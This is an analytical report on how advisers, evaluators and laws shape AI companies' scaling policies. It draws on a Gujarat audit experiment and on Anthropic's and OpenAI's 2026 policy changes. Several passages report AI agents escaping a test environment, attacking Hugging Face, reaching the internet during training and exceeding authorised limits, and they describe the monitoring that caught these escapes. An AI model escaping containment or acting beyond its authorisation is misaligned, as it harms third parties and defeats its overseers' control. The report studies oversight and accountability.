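Evaluators differ from other advisers because they may have to report that their client is dangerous. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied a similar conflict of interest in Gujarat, India. Plants that could pollute heavily had to choose and pay an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

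The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them had a different system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
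- In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

Under the old system, auditors who reported violations risked losing clients, while those known for leniency could attract more. Random assignment removed both incentives because plants could no longer choose their auditors. The higher fee covered the cost of proper measurements. Auditors could still have kept the money and invented the numbers, or taken bribes from the plants, but the repeat visits made this riskier. The bonus rewarded auditors directly for accuracy.

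At the end of the second year, Duflo and colleagues compared the auditors' readings with independent ones from the same plants. These are approximately the shares of readings that were within the legal limits:

| | According to auditors | According to independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

The new system cut the gap from about 29 percentage points to five, eliminating about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

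Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). This estimate depends partly on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high pollution readings, and capping those readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Pollution could fall without compliance rising much because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator had threatened to close plants, or cut off their power, in more than 70% of cases where they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they exceeded it by up to 50%. The worst polluters therefore faced the greatest risk of punishment once auditors reported truthfully.

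The study does not show that independence alone would have achieved this, because every plant in the new system received all the changes together. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses began. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the system depended on the others. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could have taken the higher fee without reporting more accurately. They also warn that the benefits might shrink over time if the people checking the auditors began to collude with them.

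### What carries over to AI companies

The Brazilian result probably overstates how often advice would lead an AI company to adopt an expensive safeguard. A mayor who sends reminder letters gains revenue, while a company that blocks some requests or delays a launch may lose customers to a rival. An AI company's safety staff are also likely to have read the public research already, so they will learn less from a forecaster's summary of it. Advice should have more effect where the company's staff lack expertise, as many software engineers do in virology, or where the adviser has private evidence.

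For technical changes that take little work, the effect could easily exceed ten points. AI companies have expert staff who can change a test within days, and they often ask for the advice themselves. But the American cities had also asked for help, and they still dropped most of the ideas they tested. Their experience suggests that an adviser should change something the company already does. Similarly, when OpenAI responded to the gpt-oss review, it was more willing to improve its existing experiments than to add tests.

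If routines matter this much, helping a company create one may be more valuable than improving a single decision. Once a scaling policy requires tests before every release, later advisers can modify that routine. An adviser who proposes a new safeguard should therefore also ask the company to name someone to run it and set a date for its first review.

The audit experiment is harder to apply. METR's outside donors already do much the same job as Gujarat's central fund, but AI companies still control evaluators' access, which gives them some of the power the plants had over their auditors. Assigning evaluators at random would weaken this power. It would also be difficult, because there are few qualified evaluators and each needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of effort.

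AI evaluation probably has less dishonesty to eliminate, too. The Gujarat auditors were inventing numbers, and there is no comparable evidence against the main AI evaluators. These evaluators are few and depend heavily on their reputations. Duflo and colleagues think this gives auditors better incentives, but add that reputation has not been enough to keep auditing reliable in the United States. An AI company is more likely to distort the evidence by limiting what evaluators may test or publish. An independent body that set the scope of the work might therefore do more good than one that only paid for it.

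Measurements should be easier to repeat on AI models than on industrial plants. A plant's emissions can change between two visits, whereas a second evaluator can run the same tests on exactly the same model. The two evaluators may still get different results if one is better at drawing out the model's abilities, but that would be useful to know.

The main reason to expect less from AI audits is the lack of penalties. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the plants it was most likely to punish reduced their pollution the most. An AI company that receives a bad evaluation mostly risks embarrassment, although new laws are beginning to add fines. Without serious consequences, more independent evaluators might report more truthfully but hardly change companies' behaviour.

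### A trial that AI companies could run

A forecasting organisation could randomise decisions instead of companies. Suppose three companies each list 20 safety decisions they expect to make in the coming year, such as whether to add a filter or which test to use for a threshold. For each decision, staff write down what they plan to do and how large they think the risk is. The organisers pair similar decisions and toss a coin to choose one from each pair. The panel makes forecasts for both, but the company sees the forecast for the chosen decision before making it, and the forecast for the other only after making that one.

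The researchers would then count how often the company departed from its written plan in each group. Reviewers who did not know which decisions had received forecasts would judge whether each departure was an improvement. Six months later, somebody would check whether any new safeguards were still running.

A trial of 60 decisions could reliably detect only a very large effect. If companies normally change their plans in 10% of cases, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if forecasts raised that figure to about 40%. Detecting a rise to 20% would take roughly 400 decisions, so companies would have to take part for several years. The researchers could detect smaller effects by also asking staff for their risk estimates again just before each decision, but a change in those estimates would only show that the forecasts had influenced what staff believed.

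Staff might apply what they learned from a forecast to decisions in the comparison group, which would make forecasts look less useful than they were. Randomising by team or by subject would reduce this problem but would leave fewer units to compare.

The most serious objection is that the organisers would withhold forecasts about real dangers. They could agree to immediately release any forecast of risk above a set level. The researchers would still count the affected decision in its original group, just as Hjort and colleagues counted invited mayors who stayed away. This would dilute the measured effect but keep the comparison fair.

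A larger trial could include a third group of decisions, for which company staff write down their own probabilities and discuss their disagreements without seeing a panel's forecast. If Newport is right that most of the benefit comes from such discussions, this group should do nearly as well as the one that receives forecasts.

Evaluators could run a similar trial with batches of model tests. For each batch, a coin toss would determine whether the company or an independent fund chose the evaluator, and another evaluator would repeat a random fifth of the tests. If evaluators chosen by companies reported fewer dangerous abilities than the repeat tests found, and those chosen by the fund did not, this would be good evidence that letting companies choose their evaluators was distorting the results. Each release can involve dozens of tests, so this trial could produce data much faster than comparing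 companies would. It would still need several companies, because one that volunteers for such scrutiny is probably more willing than its rivals to hear bad news.

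## Whether companies keep their scaling policies

A company can drop a rule from its scaling policy before the rule becomes hard to keep. The clearest example is from February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

### What Anthropic removed

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic still described version 2.2, in force until version 3.0 replaced it, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 turned many of the stronger protections into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic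 would not promise to follow alone.

The pledge had always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic broadened it. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The third version therefore mainly changed the default, from promising strong safeguards unless rivals' were weak to promising weaker ones unless rivals adopt stronger ones or Anthropic has a clear lead.

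Anthropic's rewrite also removed a threshold that its models were close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and it kept every safeguard already in place, so the protection lost was against future, more capable models.

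### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's main reason for no longer binding itself to pause was that a company that pauses alone may let careless rivals take the lead, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It had also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the danger was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and ambiguous results were unlikely to do that. It told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

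Another, more awkward reason for Anthropic was that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so might force it to pause.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would stop building models it could not control. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now saw companies' safety promises as worthless. Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first. They thought a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release would not get the same reaction. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they concluded that an honest policy was better than a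 promise Anthropic would not keep.

If they are right about the old pledge, removing it reduced protection less than it seemed to. If Anthropic had a 10% chance of honouring it, for example, the rewrite removed only a tenth of the protection that the pledge appeared to offer. Anyone who had persuaded Anthropic to make the pledge had likewise achieved only a tenth of what they appeared to.

The old policy did affect what Anthropic built. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers for dangerous biological content to comply with the ASL-3 standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. That same month, however, in what it called a minor revision, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

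### What outsiders contributed to the rewrite

Anthropic credited no outside adviser in its announcement of the new policy. *TIME* reported in February 2026 that METR's policy director, Chris Painter, had read an early draft with Anthropic's permission. He found the change understandable, but saw it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. METR was therefore consulted in some form but did not prevent the change. Nothing public shows whether anything Painter said altered the final text.

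Outside readers had some influence after publication. They pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic revised both in version 3.1 that April. It explained that its threshold for automated research concerned the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers, and that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the policy doesn't cover, but it did not restore the obligation to pause.

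Anthropic had already weakened the threshold for self-replication, which was METR's clearest contribution to the first policy. From October 2024, if a model reached the threshold, Anthropic would only have had to run further tests and prepare safeguards faster, because it no longer thought such abilities were dangerous enough at that level to require more. Anthropic may well have been right, but the original rule that METR helped to design was in force for only 13 months, and no model triggered it.

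### A threshold crossed by forecast

On November 10, 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had met the new policy's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with the earlier ones. On October 26, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

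Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. Under its policy, a doubling in the pace of progress counts whether Anthropic has observed it or only expects it. A forecast therefore triggered a capability threshold, but Anthropic's own staff seem to have made that forecast. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models they had in mind or how much acceleration they expected.

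METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that the factor was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

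The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's 11-week investigation estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. Because the interval includes two, a company could honestly report being above or below a threshold of two.

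METR's work may have prompted Anthropic's decision. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review, so it must have seen the text before November 5. Suppose an investigator begins 30% confident that METR's work caused the decision. She thinks Anthropic was twice as likely to decide within a week of METR's publication if METR's work was the cause, which raises her confidence to 46%. But Anthropic gave expected progress as its reason, whereas METR's review was about models from July. If she thinks Anthropic had a 40% chance of giving that reason if METR's work caused the decision and a 70% chance if it did not, her confidence falls to about 33%. Anthropic's warning on November 2 also suggests that it was already moving towards the decision.

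Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to working on much stronger security, recording all its critical development work and searching the records for signs of danger, and submitting its reports on these projects to outside review. The company also had to become better at finding jailbreaks than everyone in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Anthropic says it had reached this goal on October 6, almost three months early. It did not have to stop, whereas under version 2.2 it would have had to pause if it lacked the safeguards for a comparable threshold, unless it used its exception for when rivals were careless.

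Anthropic may soon change its scaling policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models. Anthropic does not currently expect that Claude could safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals and its new rules

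OpenAI has had a similar exception since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI does not appear to have announced such an adjustment, so nobody knows how strictly it would apply these conditions. The announcement is the most useful condition because it would at least let outsiders see when competition had weakened a safeguard.

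OpenAI's biggest changes in 2026 followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and made its rules stricter. By August 18, it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and its new monitoring used about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The *Financial Times* reported at about the same time that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

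On September 28, OpenAI argued that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This goes beyond OpenAI's own rule on developing Critical models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents the "safety case", a structured argument supported by evidence, as the ideal, but says such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear plants.

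By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also commits OpenAI to training frontier models without live internet access. Its leaders still judge whether the protections are good enough. The Safety Advisory Group may review their decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board oversees them.

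Some evidence suggests that the new monitoring works. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a better test in September, when a model in training found a way onto the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

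METR and Redwood Research helped OpenAI understand the July attack, but they published their findings on August 26, after the rewrite had begun. They may have influenced it privately. The attack is enough to explain why OpenAI wanted new rules, so any effect the investigators had was probably on what those rules require.

### Scores, breaches and late publication

No study seems to measure how often companies follow their scaling policies. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in them. Wang, Huang and colleagues came closer in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which uses a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against the eight promises they made to the American government from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On the promise to protect model weights, the average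 was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero for security may still have protected its weights, since it may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. The study therefore measures a mixture of compliance and openness. Even so, it is worrying that outsiders could find no evidence that most of the companies had kept one of their more important promises.

The most detailed account of a company breaking its own scaling policy comes from the company. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its policy in four ways during the first year:

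- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which may have required an update.
- Some tests left out basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities.
- Tests in one area were not designed to show whether the model was far enough below the dangerous level.

Anthropic judged that none of its failures to follow its scaling policy had created more than a minimal risk. One was a trivial delay. A more serious one was that, as Anthropic admitted, its methods could not confidently predict the sixfold safety margin on which the policy relied. It responded partly by relaxing the rules, for example by testing every six months instead of every three. Anthropic argued that less frequent tests may be better ones, and that may be true, but a company can also improve its compliance record by rewriting the rules it breaks.

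Outsiders have exposed most of the known failures at other companies. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety information until weeks later. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group thought the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. An adviser who had noticed the ambiguity earlier could have made the policy much easier to enforce without changing what OpenAI meant by it.

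### What triggered the restraint of 2026

Companies have also held back when their policies did not clearly require it. These were the main cases in 2026:

| Decision | What seems to have prompted it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Its own tests |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (August) | The attack on Hugging Face, and probably Astra's ability in cybersecurity |
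| OpenAI limits access to Astra's full cyber abilities (September) | The Critical threshold in its policy |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | Its agents' unauthorised activity on the internet |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Its own tests |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | A stricter standard that it had set itself |

Astra is the only case here in which a published threshold clearly played a part. On September 1, OpenAI classified the model as Critical in cybersecurity and gave only a small group of testers access to its full abilities. Anyone who helped OpenAI define that threshold could claim some credit for the restriction, but OpenAI might well have imposed it without a written threshold. Five months earlier, Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview for much the same reason, although its policy didn't require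 it to.

The two training pauses followed incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so the first warning came from a victim, not an outside adviser. Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced it to the agent that reached the internet on September 20. The Associated Press linked it to incidents that summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Neither account gives an evaluator's finding as the cause.

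OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI later confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a planned product is a commercial sacrifice, so this is good evidence that OpenAI sometimes acts on its own tests. It is weaker evidence that the company follows its scaling policy, because OpenAI has not said that the model crossed a particular threshold.

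Anthropic's delay is harder to assess. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that it would last at least six weeks, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and make its behaviour more reliable. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve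 safety*).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training begins. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products that autumn, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. The complaint is reasonable, but the piece concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing. A false statement to investors could have serious legal consequences, so the delay was probably real. Outsiders still can't tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway for ordinary technical reasons.

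METR was probably already investigating Anthropic's research when the company decided on the delay. METR may have influenced the decision, though the reasons Amodei gave do not depend on anything METR found.

These cases suggest that companies often act without advice when their own evidence is alarming enough. If a company has a 70% chance of holding back a model after a bad internal test, an adviser who agrees with the test can raise that chance by at most 30 percentage points. An adviser can make more of a difference when the company has missed a danger or is inclined to explain it away. However, the list probably exaggerates how often companies show restraint, because they announce when they hold back a model but seldom when they consider doing so and decide against it.

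### What the law adds

Legislators have made some of these promises enforceable. They have done less to require outside advice:

| Rule | Outside evaluation | Forecasts | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required for the most capable models, with exceptions | Required, but the company may make its own | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Companies must disclose how they use it | Not required | January 2026 |
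| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly requires disclosure | Not required | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Companies promise to have an outside auditor | Not required | Signed in September 2026, not enforceable |

The EU's code gives advisers the largest role. Companies that choose to sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. Signatories must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, and may use combined forecasts and surveys to do so. A company could use FRI's work to meet this legal duty, or it could rely on its own staff.

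California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Its requirement that developers follow a published safety framework does not necessarily make their scaling policies binding. Anthropic, for example, meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The campaigner Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says this framework is weaker and has no binding rules on models used inside the company. If an adviser persuades Anthropic to add a safeguard to its scaling policy, California may therefore be unable to enforce it.

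Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but courts cannot enforce these promises.

Amodei now wants much stronger rules. His proposal of November 30 would require companies to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block their training or release. Anthropic's support for such rules has been inconsistent. Calvin criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress because it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's later essay opposed a broad override of state laws.

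If regulators could block a release, companies would have a much stronger reason to act on an evaluator's findings. Laws that only require audits, such as the one in Illinois, help less with the problem that Anthropic's rewrite exposed. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its policy, but the company can avoid this by weakening the policy first, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the policy.

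## How to assess an adviser whose client ignores the policy

An adviser can do good work and still prevent no harm, because the company decides what to do with the advice. The company may reject it, adopt it and then break the resulting rule, or weaken the rule before it applies. It may also keep the rule only because doing so never conflicts with its interests. A funder should judge both the adviser and the company differently in each case.

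### Rejected, broken, weakened or untested

A rejected recommendation is weak evidence about either the adviser or the company until somebody reads the company's reasons. For example, OpenAI probably had the better argument when it kept ProtocolQA in its tests of gpt-oss. A long run of rejections is more informative. If an adviser gives each of ten recommendations a 30% chance of being accepted, and the decisions are independent, the adviser should expect the company to reject all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If the company does reject all ten, the adviser has probably misjudged it, even if every recommendation was correct.

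If a company adopts a rule and breaks it, the company deserves most of the blame. But the adviser should have made sure the rule was clear, and should have known whether the company had broken similar rules before. Anyone who had advised on the ambiguous wording that OpenAI cited in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would share some responsibility for it.

A company that weakens a rule may have learned that the rule was mistaken, or may want to avoid what it requires. The adviser deserves credit for any protection the rule gave while it was in force. The funder should also ask whether the adviser could have foreseen the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, had written years earlier that voluntary commitments could include "escape clauses" for when a less careful rival was close to overtaking. As a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out, he referred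 readers to wording that METR had suggested. METR had therefore foreseen the pressure that Anthropic later gave as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause. An adviser who supplies an escape clause should expect the company to use it, and should allow for that when estimating the rule's value.

A rule that has never required a sacrifice from the company gives no evidence about whether the company would keep it. A funder might be 50% confident that a company always keeps its rules, and think that otherwise it would keep a rule requiring a real sacrifice only a fifth of the time. After a year in which the rule never applies, the funder should still be 50% confident. If the rule applies once and the company makes a real sacrifice to keep it, the funder's confidence should rise to 83%. The adviser may have done well in either year, since protection against an unlikely event usually goes unused.

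A company can also break a rule and make it look untested by not declaring that its model has crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy encouraged this. A funder therefore needs somebody outside the company to judge whether the model has crossed it.

### Defences that a funder can check

Sound recommendations sometimes fail, but an ignored adviser could use that to excuse any record unless they stated the odds beforehand. If an adviser gave each recommendation a 20% chance of success, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 11%, and the chance of 20 in a row only about 1%. Funders can record their expectations too. Coefficient Giving often has its grantmakers predict the results of their grants so that they can test their judgement later.

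Karnofsky argues that scaling policies can work even if companies don't treat them as binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls helping METR develop and pitch the idea in 2023. One goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because it would be embarrassing to reach a threshold without them. He helped design both the original idea and the rewrite, so he has an interest in defending them. But a funder can check his argument by asking when a company hired people to build a safeguard, how much it spent, and whether its earlier plans already included the work. Anthropic's account of building better classifiers to meet its ASL-3 standard gives his argument some support.

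Another defence is that a written threshold lets outsiders see when a company has crossed it. For example, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several experts argued in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the models involved had met OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI had promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. When Nolan asked whether the models met the definition, OpenAI did not answer, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

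With the threshold, critics could ask a precise question but not answer it definitively. One version of Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the Midas Project's founder acknowledged that the attack might not have shown this. In August, OpenAI reported that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical. But OpenAI had ample reason to look into this because of the attack, so the critics' questions may have added little.

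An adviser could test a threshold's wording before the company adopts it by writing ten short descriptions of imaginary models and asking several outsiders to decide independently which had crossed the threshold. If the outsiders disagreed about four of the ten, the company could probably dispute an accusation that it had broken its policy.

Outsiders who spot a possible breach also need somebody who can act on it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reports that the Midas Project made another complaint in September, alleging that OpenAI had not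 published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither accusation depends on how OpenAI worded its thresholds. An adviser who wanted credit for the lawsuit would need to show that the state's lawyers relied on the policy, for instance by pointing to where the complaint quotes it.

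### Whether the advice reached the law

Advice that one company ignores may still influence legislators or other companies. The most convincing evidence of this would be a law that copied a threshold the adviser had written, especially one with an unusual number or phrase. California's SB 53 copies the structure of a scaling policy but doesn't set a particular capability threshold. It requires a large developer to disclose how it "defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk", as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers must also report whether a new model reached any of these thresholds, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

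An adviser who persuaded one company to choose a stricter threshold for biological weapons can therefore claim little credit for SB 53. METR has a better claim, because it promoted the general idea. A California State Assembly committee said that the capability thresholds in an earlier version of the bill came from recommendations in a working group's report. An investigator could read that report, see whose work it cites for those recommendations, and ask the group's members whether they had intended to make them before reading that work.

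Supporters of scaling policies disagree about how much this achieved. One wrote in the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's rewrite that the policies had always depended heavily on becoming regulation, and that he now thought this extremely unlikely. Karnofsky replied to another critic that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice already contained significant elements of the idea. They seem to have had different laws in mind. Legislators have required companies to write policies and follow them, but mostly left the companies to decide what would make them stop.

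Incidents can also change a company's position on regulation more than advisers do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked for a stronger version in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack. An expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead over smaller competitors.

### Lending credibility to a weak policy

An adviser can do harm even when the company ignores its advice, because its involvement may make the company look more careful than it is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments may help to "build confidence in safety claims", which is useful if the claims are true. But if a company publicises an assessment and ignores its findings, customers and legislators may trust the company more than they should.

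Some people relied on Anthropic's old pledge. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims, but was surprised by how few details he had seen of who had promised what to whom. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

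Nobody has shown how much METR's association with the policy added to this trust. A funder can check for the problem in future by searching a company's job advertisements, testimony to legislators and investor documents for the adviser's name. If the company overstates what the adviser found, the adviser should correct it publicly. An adviser whose contract forbids such corrections may do more harm by creating misplaced trust than good by giving advice.

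### Talent and money drawn from other work

After Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy, a LessWrong commenter argued that helping companies write conditional promises had been a huge waste of resources. The commenter said that in 2023, people worried about AI could have concentrated on persuading governments to slow it down directly. Instead, the commenter guessed, about 60% of the field's talent and funding went into promises that a company would take precautions if its models became dangerous, and into evaluators such as METR and Apollo that could test whether the models were dangerous.

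Others thought this was exaggerated. One pointed to work by Redwood Research and others on preventing AI from pursuing the wrong goals, and said METR and Apollo had moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier. Karnofsky replied that evaluations had been popular before scaling policies existed and were useful for other reasons. He also doubted that campaigning for an immediate slowdown would have achieved more, since governments had shown even less interest in that.

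METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that only two or three of its current employees had left full-time technical jobs in AI safety to join. A critic replied by naming 14 METR staff who had been involved in AI safety for years and would probably have worked on something related otherwise. Barnes responded that many of them had not held full-time technical safety jobs, and that the UK's AISI was much larger than METR or Apollo. But the critic also valued people who could run organisations or persuade the public, whom Barnes's original count left out.

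How much the field loses when METR hires these people depends on the work they would have done instead, and their previous jobs are only a rough guide to that. METR or its funders could ask each new employee about the best other offer they had. If most would otherwise have joined an AI company's product team, the field has lost little. If most would have campaigned for stronger laws, the loss depends on how well those campaigns would have gone.

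### Whether testing models speeds up AI

Evaluators may also speed up AI progress. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, whose author once built a task for METR's test suite, argues that METR's graph of time horizons probably attracted investment. It quotes two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents. The piece compares the graph to Moore's law, the prediction that computer chips would improve at a steady rate. Chip companies came to treat that rate as a target, so the prediction helped bring about the progress it described.

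A commenter replied that METR only published the graph in March 2025, after companies had released several of the models on it, and that progress depends on computing power and research rather than on anyone's graph. So the graph did not start the trend, but it could still have led investors to pay for more computing power. The Sequoia quotation shows that investors noticed the graph, which is some evidence of influence. Showing that the graph sped up AI would require evidence that an investor put in more money than planned because of it.

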